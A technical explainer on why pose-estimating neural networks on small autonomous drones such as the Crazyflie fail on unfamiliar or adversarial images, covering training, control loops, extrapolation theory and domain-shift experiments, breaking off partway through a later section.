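# Out-of-distribution images and the failure of pose-estimating neural networks on autonomous drones

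## How a small drone turns a camera image into motion

Many autonomous drones steer using a neural network that takes an image from the drone's camera and estimates the position of a person to follow, a gate to fly through, or the drone itself inside a building. A controller turns the estimate into motor commands, dozens of times a second on the faster systems. This works well when the images resemble those in the network's training data. On an unfamiliar image, the network still returns an estimate in the same format, but the estimate may be badly wrong.

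A palm-sized drone might have to hover 1.3 m in front of a walking person, using a neural network whose developers collected their training images in one laboratory. If the person walks into a corridor with a boldly patterned wall and low sun behind them, the camera image will be unlike anything in the training data. The network might then estimate the distance as 2.1 m when it is still 1.3 m, and the drone would fly forward when it should not. The wrong estimate has the same form as the accurate ones from a minute earlier, and the controller processes it in the same way.

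### Basic terms

The *pose* of an object or a camera is its position and orientation. A *relative* pose is measured from the drone, for example two metres ahead, half a metre to the left and turned 20 degrees away. Regression means predicting a quantity on a continuous scale, rather than picking a label from a list as in classification. In *pose regression*, a network outputs the pose directly as numbers, with no intermediate geometric calculation such as finding landmarks in the image and working out distances from the angles between them.

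The *training distribution* is the range of images and poses in the training data, together with how often each kind occurs. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is an image that is unlikely under that distribution. The boundary is vague, and in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note that researchers have no generally agreed definition and often leave the meaning implicit. They treat data as pairs of an input and its correct answer. Training pairs come from one probability distribution, and deployment pairs may come from another. If only the inputs change, while the correct answer for each input stays the same, the change is a *covariate shift*. Their example is a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model built on daytime images. An unfamiliar room is also a covariate shift, because if a person is 1.3 m away, the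 correct distance is 1.3 m regardless of the wallpaper.

*Domain shift* is a systematic difference between training and deployment images, such as a new room, camera or light. It describes whole collections of images, whereas a single OOD image can appear in any setting. Sinha and colleagues add that a model may do badly on rare inputs even without a shift, because its finite training set held too few of them. According to the survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), the danger for robots in open settings is that networks can be both wrong and over-confident on OOD data.

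OOD inputs can occur by accident, but someone can also produce one on purpose, most often with an *adversarial patch*. This is a visible region of the image, such as a printed pattern, whose pixels have been optimised to change the network's output when the patch comes into view. The person running the optimisation can sometimes choose which error the network makes, which isn't possible with an accidental input. Test flights in many different rooms give some evidence about accidental failures but much less about patches, because the optimisation searches for images that the testers never tried.

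### PULP-Frontnet: from the image to four numbers

Palossi, Zimmerman and colleagues presented PULP-Frontnet, a pose-regression network that many later studies built on, in *Fully Onboard AI-powered Human-Drone Pose Estimation* (2021). They designed it for the Crazyflie 2.1, a 27 g quadrotor about 10 cm across. The drone has to stay at a constant distance in front of a freely moving person. "PULP" stands for parallel ultra-low-power, the design of the chip that runs the network on board.

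The drone's small size explains much of its design. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) estimates that drones under 50 g have roughly a tenth of a watt available for computing. Two cameras on a frame narrower than 10 cm sit too close together to measure depth accurately, and lidar is too heavy. Building a detailed visual map of the surroundings takes more computation than the chips can supply. The drone therefore relies on one camera and a small network. The Crazyflie also carries a downward distance sensor and an optical-flow sensor, which measures movement from the shift of the picture between frames, but both track the drone's own motion. Nothing else on board measures the person's position, so the drone cannot check the network's estimate against another measurement.

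The camera produces a grey image of 162×162 pixels, which the software crops to 160×96. The cropped image then passes through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position, so each grid produces a map of where a certain local pattern occurs. After each layer, the network rescales the values and sets negative ones to zero. The first layer uses 5×5 grids and halves the width and height. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 square, which halves them again. Three blocks follow, each with two convolutional layers that use 3×3 grids, and each block halves the width and height once more. The final map has 5×3 positions with 128 values at each, or 1,920 numbers in total.

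The last layer takes four weighted sums of those 1,920 numbers. The sums are the network's output:

- *x*, the distance to the person straight ahead;
- *y*, the sideways offset;
- *z*, the height;
- *θ*, the yaw, which is the direction in which the person's head faces, as a rotation about the vertical axis.

The network has no fifth output to flag images from which it cannot estimate a pose, or to indicate how reliable the other four outputs are. Each output is a weighted sum, so it has a value for any image, even one of an empty room.

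The largest version of the network has roughly 304,000 parameters, the weights set during training, and needs about 14 million multiply-and-add operations per image. This is tiny for a computer vision network. The earlier network on which Palossi's team based its design needed about seven times as many operations and ran on a desktop computer, which processed video streamed from a larger drone.

### What the network learned from

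Palossi and colleagues recorded the training images in a single 10×10 m room, where twelve motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers to supply the true pose for every image. They fixed the drone level on a wheeled cart rather than flying it, and an operator pushed the cart around the room at camera heights between 1.20 and 1.45 m while a person walked about with a marker on a cap or headband. They recorded ten people of various ages, heights and hairstyles, one session each, and obtained 6,657 frames in 25 minutes. They deliberately changed the lighting and other parts of the room's set-up between sessions, and some backgrounds contain furniture, equipment and bystanders.

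Six sessions were used for training and four for evaluation, so that no person appears in both. The published image counts do not quite fit that split. The test set has about 4,000 images, and *Training on the Fly* (2024), a later study with the same network, reports 2,600 training samples. Those counts would be expected from four training sessions and six test sessions. Either way, the network learned from a few thousand images of at most six people in one room.

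To extend this material, the team randomly altered the images during training. It varied contrast, brightness and blur, darkened the corners as the real lens does, and mirrored pictures left to right while flipping the signs of *y* and *θ* to match. A quadrotor tilts its nose down to accelerate and up to brake, and the camera tilts with it, but the cart recordings contain no tilted views. The team imitated tilts of up to about 14 degrees in either direction by cropping each image to 96 of its 160 rows at a random height. Augmentation of this kind widens the training distribution in the ways the developers thought of, but it adds no new rooms.

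Training then adjusted the parameters to reduce the *L1 loss*, the sum of the absolute errors of the four outputs:

loss = |*x̂* − *x*| + |*ŷ* − *y*| + |*ẑ* − *z*| + |*θ̂* − *θ*|

The hats mark the network's estimates. The loss weights a metre of position error the same as a radian (57 degrees) of yaw error. It has no term for recognising an image that is unusable for estimating pose. It is computed only on training images, so it does not directly constrain the network's output for other images.

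The chip has no hardware for decimal arithmetic, so the network is also quantised. *Quantisation* rounds each value down to the nearest permitted level: *Q*(*t*) = *ε*⌊*t*/*ε*⌋, where *ε* is the gap between neighbouring levels and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. PULP-Frontnet uses 256 levels for intermediate values and 128 for weights, so every number fits into 8 bits instead of 32. After further training, the quantised network matched the full-precision version on the test images to within noise.

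### From four numbers to the motors

The vision chip sends each estimate to a second processor, which handles flight control. This processor first converts the relative pose into a fixed frame of reference, using its own record of how the drone has moved. The result goes into a *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that combines a model of motion with noisy measurements to estimate position and velocity. The motion model here is a simple one. Between two images the person moves on at the current velocity, and the velocity itself changes by small random accelerations. Each network estimate counts as a measurement:

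measured pose = true pose + noise

The filter assumes that the noise has a mean of zero and a fixed covariance, which describes how widely the errors scatter. Palossi and colleagues also treat the four outputs as independent and acknowledge that this ignores how the errors depend on where the person stands.

The filter assumes that the network's errors have a mean of zero and a fixed covariance. These assumptions suit a network whose errors scatter around the true value. One bad estimate among many good ones then moves the filtered position only a little. Unfamiliar surroundings can break both assumptions. Because the covariance is fixed, the weight of a new estimate depends only on constants and timing, so an estimate from an unfamiliar image counts as much as one from a familiar one. Because the mean is assumed to be zero, the filter doesn't correct for a lasting offset. If the network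 places a standing person one metre too far away in every frame, the filter settles on the wrong position, and a drone that aims for a distance of 1.3 m ends up 0.3 m from the person's face.

From the filtered pose the controller computes a target position 1.3 m in front of the person, in the direction in which the head is facing, and a velocity that brings the drone there:

*v* = (target position − drone position)/*τ* + estimated velocity of the person

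Here *τ* is the time the designers allow for reaching the target. The second term lets the drone keep pace with someone who walks steadily. A separate rule turns the drone towards the person. The software caps the speed at 1 m/s and the turning rate at 0.8 radians per second. Because of the speed cap, a wrong estimate can carry the drone at most one metre in the wrong direction for each second the error lasts.

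The target lies on a circle of radius 1.3 m around the person, so a yaw error shifts the target even if the estimate of the person's position is perfect. An error of 0.48 radians, the network's average on the test set, shifts it by about 0.6 m. A sudden jump in the estimates affects the formula twice, once directly and once through the estimated velocity, which rises because the filter treats part of the jump as movement.

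The last stage sets the drone's tilt 100 times a second and corrects it 500 times a second. It relies on the gyroscope, the accelerometer and the two downward sensors, and does not use the network's output to keep the drone level. A wrong pose estimate can therefore send the drone to the wrong place in smooth, stable flight.

### Accuracy on the test images and in flight

Two measures of accuracy recur in this field. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the difference between estimate and truth, in metres or radians. It is easy to read but hard to compare between outputs, because a quantity that hardly varies is easy to guess. *R²* corrects for this:

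*R²* = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

A perfect network scores 100%. A network that always guesses the mean of the test set scores 0%, and one that does worse scores below zero.

The team tested three versions of PULP-Frontnet. Each is named for the width of its input image and the number of pattern maps in its first layer, in that order.

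| Version | Images per second | MAE *x* (m) | MAE *y* (m) | MAE *z* (m) | MAE yaw (rad) | Median position error in flight (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160×32 | 48 | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.101 | 0.482 | 0.41 |
| 160×16 | 111 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.110 | 0.492 | 0.61 |
| 80×32 | 135 | 0.226 | 0.178 | 0.106 | 0.556 | 0.63 |
| True pose from motion capture | 30 | – | – | – | – | 0.26 |

Errors of about 0.2 m in *x* and *y* are good for a small grey image, and the *R²* values of 70% and 67% for the 160×32 version support this. The height error is lower, at 0.10 m, but height varies little. *Deep Neural Network Architecture Search for Accurate Visual Pose Estimation aboard Nano-UAVs* (Cereda, Crupi and colleagues, 2023) found that always guessing the mean height gives an error of only 0.17 m. For yaw, guessing the mean gives an error of 0.55 radians, compared with the network's 0.48, and the network's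 *R²* was 12%. On the test images, then, the network located people well but estimated which way they were facing only slightly better than guessing the mean would.

The flights went better than these figures suggest. Two people from outside the training set walked a fixed 50-second path: forwards and backwards, sideways, along a quarter circle, then a half turn on the spot. They timed their steps with a metronome and followed marks on the floor. The team had noticed that people slow down when the drone reacts poorly, so it told both walkers to ignore the drone. The drone completed all 18 flights, three per person with each version of the network. The best version had a median position error of 0.41 m, compared with 0.26 m when the controller received the true pose from motion capture.

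In flight, the 160×32 version reached an *R²* of 87% for *x* and *y*, and its score for yaw rose from 12% to 71%. Palossi and colleagues attribute this to the *closed loop*, in which each estimate moves the drone and so changes the next image. A drone that follows well sees the person from the front and at close range, which is the easiest view to interpret, so its next estimate is also good. The test images, by contrast, included many people who were far away, turned away or partly out of the frame. In a closed loop, a poor estimate can also lead to a worse view.

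The flights also include a small example of this. When the drone nears its target, it tilts back to brake. The tilt changes the image, so the estimated distance rises slightly and the drone tips forward again to get closer. This oscillation stayed minor when training included tilt augmentation. Networks that the team had trained without it flew unstably, even though the room was equally familiar and the camera was the same. Their estimates were otherwise usable, but their training images lacked the few degrees of tilt that occur in flight.

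These results are solid evidence about familiar conditions, although two walkers are a small sample. Palossi's team describes only one room, the one with the motion-capture cameras, so the tests compare new people with known people but not new surroundings with known ones. The walkers followed a script at a set pace and wanted the experiment to work. Nobody carried a patterned object or tried to mislead the drone. When Cereda and colleagues flew the same network with a new person in a new environment, it completed 85% of the path on average.

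### What drones use now

*NanoCockpit* (Cereda, Giusti and Palossi, 2026) reports that the Crazyflie appears in 381 of 586 publications on very small quadrotors from 2020 to 2024. The three also flew PULP-Frontnet, the 2021 network, again, with a Kalman filter and a follow-me controller as before, at a target distance of 1.5 m. The mean position error was 0.80 m at 48 images per second and 0.96 m at 12. A network with seven times as many parameters, running on a remote computer over Wi-Fi, reduced the error to 0.65 m. The higher image rate probably helped because the filter averages out more of the random noise when it receives more estimates per second. It would not average out an error that repeats from one image to the next.

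Larger drones can carry stronger computers and often split the task between networks. *FlyPose* (Farooq, Brenner and Stütz, 2026) uses one network to draw boxes around people and a second to produce a map for each of 17 body points, showing how likely the point is to be at each pixel. This design can return no box, or a map without a clear peak, which gives some sign of uncertainty that PULP-Frontnet lacks. Domain shift still affects the person detector. Before any training on aerial images, it scored about 61 out of 100 on ground-level photographs and about 10 on a set of drone images. Training on aerial data raised the drone-image score only to 21, so part of the gap reflects harder images with very small people in them. Consumer drones from DJI, Autel and Skydio also have camera-based tracking, typically at up to 20 m for a person, according to *FlyTrap* (2025).

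Direct pose regression remains in use on the newest small drones. In *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates*, Carlotti, Antonazzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the pose of a racing gate using a Crazyflie 2.1 Brushless with a faster chip and a network of 6 million parameters, about twenty times the size of PULP-Frontnet. They trained the network on 75,000 simulated images and tested it on real ones. Its distance estimates were off by 52 cm on average, compared with 57 cm for guessing the mean, and its yaw error was 33.5 degrees, worse than the 20.9 degrees for guessing the mean. The 52 cm figure understates the raw error because the team first subtracted the model's constant offset. Further training on real flights, using the drone's own record of its motion instead of true poses, cut the errors to 26 cm and 13 degrees. The adapted network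 still returns a pose without a measure of uncertainty, and the team lists uncertainty estimation as future work.

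## Why a pose network answers wrongly but plausibly on unfamiliar images

Several factors make a pose network's estimates less accurate on unfamiliar images. Some of them also tend to keep the estimates plausible, which makes the errors harder to notice.

### Training constrains the function only where there is data

Many different functions would match the true poses equally well on the training images and differ widely on others. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states the general point: for any finite window of training data, infinitely many processes agree inside the window to any chosen tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it. Its example is the sine curve between −π and π. The polynomial

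*x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − *x*⁷/5,040 + *x*⁹/362,880

stays within 0.01 of the sine throughout that interval. At *x* = 2π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. If measurements from the interval are accurate only to 0.01, they cannot settle which of the two curves a network should continue.

More data from the same range improves the fit within that range. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted the curve *x*² with small networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative values to zero. PULP-Frontnet also uses ReLUs. A network built from weighted sums and ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces, and these networks could have at most twelve bends between pieces. The error was 0.399 with 5 training points and 0.052 with 150. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement came from better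 placement. Beyond the data, nothing guides the placement of bends, and the last straight piece continues in the same direction.

Images make the problem much larger, because an input of 160×96 pixels has 15,360 values instead of one. Rocha and colleagues note that the number of straight pieces needed for an error of *ε* grows in proportion to *ε*^(−*d*/2), where *d* is the number of inputs. An error of 0.01 requires roughly 100 pieces with two inputs and 10 billion with ten. Pose networks can work at all because photographs from one room occupy a tiny, highly structured part of the space of possible images. Photographs from another room may occupy a different part, where the training data do little to constrain the output.

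### A regression output has no confidence attached

A classifier usually outputs a score for every label, and nearly equal scores are at least weak evidence of uncertainty. PULP-Frontnet outputs four numbers that don't indicate how uncertain its estimate is.

The network's internal features may not always distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) that a classifier trained on a single domain discards the information that identifies the domain, because this information never helps with the training task. They write this as *I*(*x*_d; *z*) = 0, meaning that the features *z* carry no information about the domain-specific part *x*_d of the image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a detector set to accept 95% of familiar images wrongly accepted 53% of unfamiliar ones.

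PULP-Frontnet also has a single training domain, the motion-capture room. However, Yang and colleagues consider classifiers and assume that the domain is useless for the task. In pose estimation, the room's appearance may help predict the pose. If it does, training favors retaining information about the room, which leads to a different kind of error.

### Cues that predict pose only in the training setting

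Training makes the network rely on any image feature that lowers the loss, including features that predict the pose in the training data but not elsewhere. Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut* and its relationship to the pose a spurious correlation.

A person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. If everyone in the training data is about 1.75 m tall, a network can estimate distance well from apparent height alone. But a 1.2 m tall child standing 3 m away looks as tall in the image as one of those adults at 4.4 m, so the network would overestimate the child's distance by 1.4 m. Background and camera pitch can supply similar cues. In the training images, a certain wall may have been visible mostly when the person stood far away, or the floor may always have met the wall at about the same height.

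Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, connect spurious correlations to gaps in the training data. If the data show camels only in deserts and never on grass, the effect of the animal can't be separated from that of the sand. In a simple version of this problem, they trained networks on a linear function of several inputs, with one input held at the same value in every training example. Outside the training range, these networks made much larger errors than networks trained on data that varied in every direction. Images from a single training room likewise have many properties that barely vary.

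A shortcut can also mislead a network that outputs a continuous number. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks to estimate age from photographs of faces and then added impulse noise, which scatters wrong pixels over the image. The estimated ages rose as the noise increased. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A check on the range of the output would not catch an estimate of 70 for a noisy picture of a 40-year-old, because 70 is a plausible age.

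### Small input changes that add up

A further cause matters most for deliberate attacks. It is easiest to understand in a network that consists of a single weighted sum over the pixel values *p*:

estimated distance = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ + constant

The image has 15,360 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255. Suppose every weight is either +0.0001 or −0.0001 m per grey level, so that changing one pixel by one level moves the estimate by a tenth of a millimetre. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by one level and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by one moves the estimate by 15,360 × 0.0001 = 1.54 m, because all the contributions have the same sign. A person looking at the two images would be unlikely to notice any difference.

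Random changes of the same size have far less effect because they mostly cancel out. With random signs, the typical shift is √15,360 × 0.0001 m, or about 1.2 cm. Choosing the signs so that every change pushes the estimate in the same direction makes the shift 124 times as large. Good performance under camera noise is therefore weak evidence that a network can resist an attack.

A patch changes fewer pixels but changes each one more. A 48×32-pixel patch covers 1,536 pixels, a tenth of the image. If each changes by 100 levels in the direction that raises the estimate, the estimate rises by 1,536 × 100 × 0.0001 = 15.4 m. In this linear network, an attacker could also choose the size and direction of the error. Changes of 10 levels would raise the estimate by 1.54 m, and reversing the direction of the changes would make the person seem closer.

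Real networks differ from the example. A pixel's influence is not constant, because a change of 100 levels switches many ReLUs on or off and alters which values pass through the pooling step. Convolution applies the same small grids of weights everywhere, so neighbouring pixels do not have independent influences of equal size. A pixel at level 250 cannot rise by 100. In a quantised network such as PULP-Frontnet, rounding can erase very small changes, and each ReLU's output is capped at the highest of its 256 levels. The network also sees a printed pattern through a lens and under changing light, so the pattern's maker controls each pixel only roughly. The figure of 15.4 m is therefore not a forecast for any actual drone. A white-box attacker can still compute the network's local sensitivity to every pixel and recompute it as the image changes.

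### Two accounts of extrapolation

Two influential accounts of how networks behave away from their training data seem to contradict each other. In one, the output keeps changing along a straight line. In the other, it settles towards a constant. A simple description of a network's last layer helps to reconcile them:

output = *w*·*φ*(*x*) + *b*

Here *φ*(*x*) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the image *x*, *w* is the list of weights in the last layer, and *b* is a constant. The output can keep growing as the features grow, and it approaches *b* as they shrink towards zero.

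**Linear growth.** Xu and colleagues studied inputs that move outwards from the origin, the point where all inputs are zero. For a direction *v* and a large distance *t*, they proved that

*f*(*tv* + *hv*) − *f*(*tv*) → *β*ᵥ*h*

so each further step of length *h* changes the output by the same amount. The remaining deviation from a straight line shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss, under an idealisation in which the layers are infinitely wide and the training steps infinitely small. Experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths gave the same pattern, often close to the edge of the training data. Straight lines fitted to the outputs outside the training range had *R²* values above 99%. Such networks therefore extrapolate badly when the true function curves. They can extrapolate correctly when it is linear and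 the training data extend in all directions.

For a camera image in which black is zero, moving outwards along such a line multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, which makes the picture brighter and raises its contrast. The camera's limited range soon stops this, since a pixel at level 100 reaches the maximum of 255 when multiplied by 2.55. A new room changes the content of the picture much more than the overall scale of its pixel values, and the theorem does not directly describe that change.

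Kang and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets, with changes in content such as blur, drawings in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its images from the training images. As the test images became easier to tell from the training images, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore the image.

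Kang and colleagues looked for the cause of this effect in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. The features of unfamiliar images overlapped less with the patterns in the network's weights, and they shrank as they passed through the later layers. The output then depended mostly on constants built into the layers, which together produced something close to the best constant guess. They also proved that a version of this shrinking occurs in deep ReLU networks that classify inputs into two groups, under simplified training conditions.

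The best constant depends on the loss. With squared loss, a constant *c* has a total loss of Σ(*c* − *yᵢ*)², which is lowest at the mean of the training answers *yᵢ*. With L1 loss, the total is Σ|*c* − *yᵢ*|. A small increase in *c* raises the loss for each answer below it and lowers the loss by the same amount for each answer above it, so the total is lowest at the median, where the two groups are equal in number. For training distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 4.3 m, the best constant is 2.0 m under squared loss and 1.5 m under L1 loss.

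PULP-Frontnet uses L1 loss, which Kang and colleagues did not test. If their finding carries over to L1 loss, the network's outputs on very unfamiliar images should drift towards the median training pose. The median sideways offset is close to zero because training mirrored images at random, which made left and right equally common. A network whose outputs had drifted all the way to the median would place every person straight ahead at a typical distance, which is plausible but often wrong.

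Research from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both accounts and narrows their scope. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that for any infinitely wide standard network, some training set leads to unbounded outputs. They also proved that adding a single *layer normalisation*, which rescales the features of each input by their own spread, keeps the expected output within a finite bound. In their tests on one-dimensional curves, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with it quickly levelled off. A bounded output can still be far from the truth, and the researchers warn that their bound may be loose. The theorem does not apply to PULP-Frontnet, which uses batch normalisation and so, in operation, rescales features by constants saved from training. Its quantisation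 does limit the output, by capping the values after each ReLU.

Rocha and colleagues tested whether linear growth depends on the ReLU's sharp corner by using the GELU, a smooth alternative that flattens out on one side. The network's error still grew in both directions.

Two papers support the idea that a network's predictions approach a constant on unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that unfamiliar images produce features closer to zero in classifiers, as Kang and colleagues' mechanism would predict. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a stronger effect for a model that works on tables of data instead of images. In that model, all inputs sufficiently far from the training data receive the same prediction. The derivation relies on an assumption that the paper describes as an idealisation, defensible only for a model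 with one attention layer.

None of these experiments used a pose network. For a drone in an unfamiliar room, drift towards a typical pose seems the better starting expectation, because pixel values stay within a fixed range while the content changes. Kang and colleagues found similar shrinking in networks with batch normalisation, which supports this expectation. The drift has known exceptions, such as the noisy faces, where the features grew and the estimates moved away from the constant. In a real room, some images could pull the estimate towards the median while others contain a misleading cue that pushes it away.

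Whether the drift toward the best constant output is noticeable depends on what the network outputs. For a classifier, the best constant gives each label a probability proportional to its frequency in the training data, so drift usually appears as rising uncertainty. A network that outputs both a mean and a standard deviation tends to output a larger standard deviation. If the network outputs only a value, as with squared or L1 loss, the output doesn't show any increase in uncertainty.

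Kang and colleagues used the drift toward a constant prediction to make a system abstain more often on unfamiliar images. Their network predicted the reward for choosing each of ten labels or for abstaining. A correct label earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. The best constant prediction was therefore −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstained more often as images became less familiar. A standard classifier almost never abstained. For a person-following drone, the best constant prediction is a typical distance, which doesn't particularly favor a safe action such as hovering.

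### Are adversarial inputs out of distribution?

An adversarial image is OOD in the sense of being unlikely under the training distribution, since an ordinary recording session would almost never produce one, but it does not behave like most accidental OOD inputs. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with a standard attack that moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. The altered digits were easy to tell from the training images, but the network's outputs moved away from the best constant prediction, and the features grew instead of shrinking. The team suggests that this happens because the attack aligns the features more closely with the network's weights.

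Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many attacks work through patterns that are predictive in ordinary images. They treat a feature *f* as a function that turns an image *x* into a number, and label two classes *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average. A useful feature is *robust* if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image, and non-robust otherwise. Training does not distinguish between the two kinds, because both reduce the loss.

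Their main experiment started from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled it as that class. To a person, almost every new label looked wrong. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for random guessing. In a harder version, a fixed rule paired each true class with a wrong one, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

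On this view, an adversarial image is unlikely as a whole but contains familiar evidence for a wrong answer. This would help explain why an attack computed for one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs and found that those that learned more from the relabelled photographs were also more vulnerable to attacks computed for a different network. Such transfer matters for black-box attacks, where the attacker may have to compute the attack on a substitute network.

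Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may have other causes and cite adversarial examples that do not use such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small details that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In pose estimation, a comparable pattern might be the edge between a person's hair and the wall behind it.

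Adversarial inputs can reasonably be called OOD if the term describes only how unlikely the image is, not why the network errs. The cause matters in practice. If an attack relies on patterns that are predictive in the training data, more images from the same rooms will not remove the weakness, and the attack may transfer to other networks. If it relies on a flaw specific to one set of weights, retraining may be enough to stop it. Ilyas and colleagues tested small alterations on classifiers, so their experiments do not establish which explanation fits a bold printed patch and a pose network. A patch can change the pixels it covers by a large amount, and it could also imitate a robust feature, such as the outline of a head.

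### What the errors do in a closed loop

The control equations published by Palossi and colleagues make it possible to work out how different errors affect the drone's flight. Take a single axis, with the person facing the drone. Let *D* be the true distance between them, *D̂* the network's estimate and Δ the desired distance. With velocity counted as positive towards the person, the command is

*v* = (*D̂* − Δ)/*τ* + *v̂*

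where *τ* is the time allowed for reaching the target and *v̂* is the filter's estimate of the person's velocity along the same axis.

The results below are derived from these equations, not observed in flight. They assume ideal tracking, in which the filter has fully caught up with the estimates and the drone reaches each commanded velocity. The desired distance is Δ = 1.3 m, as in the published flights, and *τ* = 1 s is illustrative.

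With a perfect network, *D̂* equals *D* and *v̂* equals the person's true velocity. The distance then changes at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = −(*D* − Δ)/*τ*

so any gap between the actual and desired distance shrinks by 63% each second. A person who starts 2.3 m away is 1.67 m away after one second and 1.44 m after two.

**A fixed bias.** Suppose the network overestimates every distance by *b*, so that *D̂* = *D* + *b*. A constant offset does not affect the estimated velocity, and the equation becomes

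d*D*/d*t* = −(*D* + *b* − Δ)/*τ*

The drone comes to rest relative to the person at *D* = Δ − *b*. With *b* = 0.2 m it hovers at 1.1 m, and with *b* = −0.5 m at 1.8 m. The feedback still works, because the estimate falls as the drone approaches, but the drone settles at the wrong distance. If *b* exceeds 1.3 m, the resting point is behind the person and the drone would fly into them.

**A constant output.** Now suppose the network returns the same distance *c* for every image, as it would after drifting completely to a constant. Because the flight software adds each estimate to the drone's own position, the calculated position of the person then moves exactly as the drone does, and the filter's estimate of the person's velocity becomes the drone's own velocity. The command is then

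new velocity = present velocity + (*c* − Δ)/*τ*

With *c* = 1.5 m, each command exceeds the present speed by 0.2 m/s. A drone starting from rest receives commands of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m/s, at which point the software's speed limit stops the increase. How long each step lasts depends on delays in the filter and the motors. The true distance *D* does not appear in the equation, so the drone does not slow down as it nears the person.

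If the estimate *c* is below the desired distance of 1.3 m, the drone accelerates backwards. If *c* is exactly 1.3 m, the drone keeps its current speed and drifts, even though the estimate matches the desired distance.

At the start of this example, the person is 1.3 m away and the network outputs 1.5 m. It is wrong by only 0.2 m, about the same as PULP-Frontnet's average error on its own test images. The danger is that the output does not respond to movement, and an average error on separate images does not measure this.

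The flight software also limits the drone's acceleration. It caps the commanded forward tilt at 12 degrees, which allows a horizontal acceleration of about 2.1 m/s². The drone therefore needs roughly half a second to reach 1 m/s, and at least a second and a half to cover 1.3 m to a stationary person.

**A weakened response.** Between these two cases lies a network that still responds to distance, but too little. Let *g* be the fraction of the response that remains:

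*D̂* = *gD* + (1 − *g*)*c*

Under the same assumptions, the drone settles at

*D* = Δ − (1 − *g*)(*c* − Δ)/*g*

With *c* = 1.5 m, the drone hovers at 1.1 m when half of the response is left and at 0.7 m when a quarter is left. The hovering distance falls to zero when about 13% is left. Even a partial drift towards a typical training distance can therefore cause a collision.

A real flight would differ from this calculation, because the person may step aside and the image changes as the drone moves. If the network fails only when the person is far away, it may respond correctly again once the drone is close enough for the view to be familiar. But if the wall behind the person causes the failure, the errors may continue for as long as the wall stays in view.

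## A person-following drone tested in an unfamiliar room

A drone running PULP-Frontnet sometimes loses the person it is following just because the room is new, with no attacker involved. Nearly all the measurements of this failure come from one research group at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Lugano, and several of its members also designed the network. The group has tested four remedies: changing the backgrounds of the training images, giving the network the drone's measured tilt, retraining it briefly in the new room, and adding a depth sensor.

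### Two laboratories and a replaced background

In *Training Lightweight CNNs for Human-Nanodrone Proximity Interaction from Small Datasets*, Ferri, Mantegazza and colleagues (2021) trained CNNs on 2,629 frames from one laboratory. They tested them on 1,119 frames of other people in the same room and on 8,737 frames from a second laboratory. Both rooms measured about 10×10 m, but they had different walls, floors, furniture, ceiling colours and lighting.

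The team trained two networks with the largest PULP-Frontnet design, reduced to three outputs: distance, sideways offset and yaw. For both, it applied the usual random changes of brightness, blur and simulated tilt to the training images. The only difference was that the team also replaced the background each time it used an image to train the second network.

To replace a background, the software first separates the person from the room. A large pre-trained network, Mask R-CNN, marks the pixels that belong to each person, and the software keeps the person with the largest bounding box, who is probably the nearest. During training, it pastes a random photograph from a collection of 15,620 indoor scenes behind that person. The person has not moved, so the correct pose stays the same while the background changes, and the background no longer helps the network predict the distance.

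Both networks scored better in the old room than in the new one. Background replacement improved all three outputs in the new room, but in the old room it improved the sideways offset and the yaw and made the distance estimates worse. Ferri and colleagues give the *R²* scores only in a chart and compare only one pair of networks, so the direction of these changes is clearer than their size.

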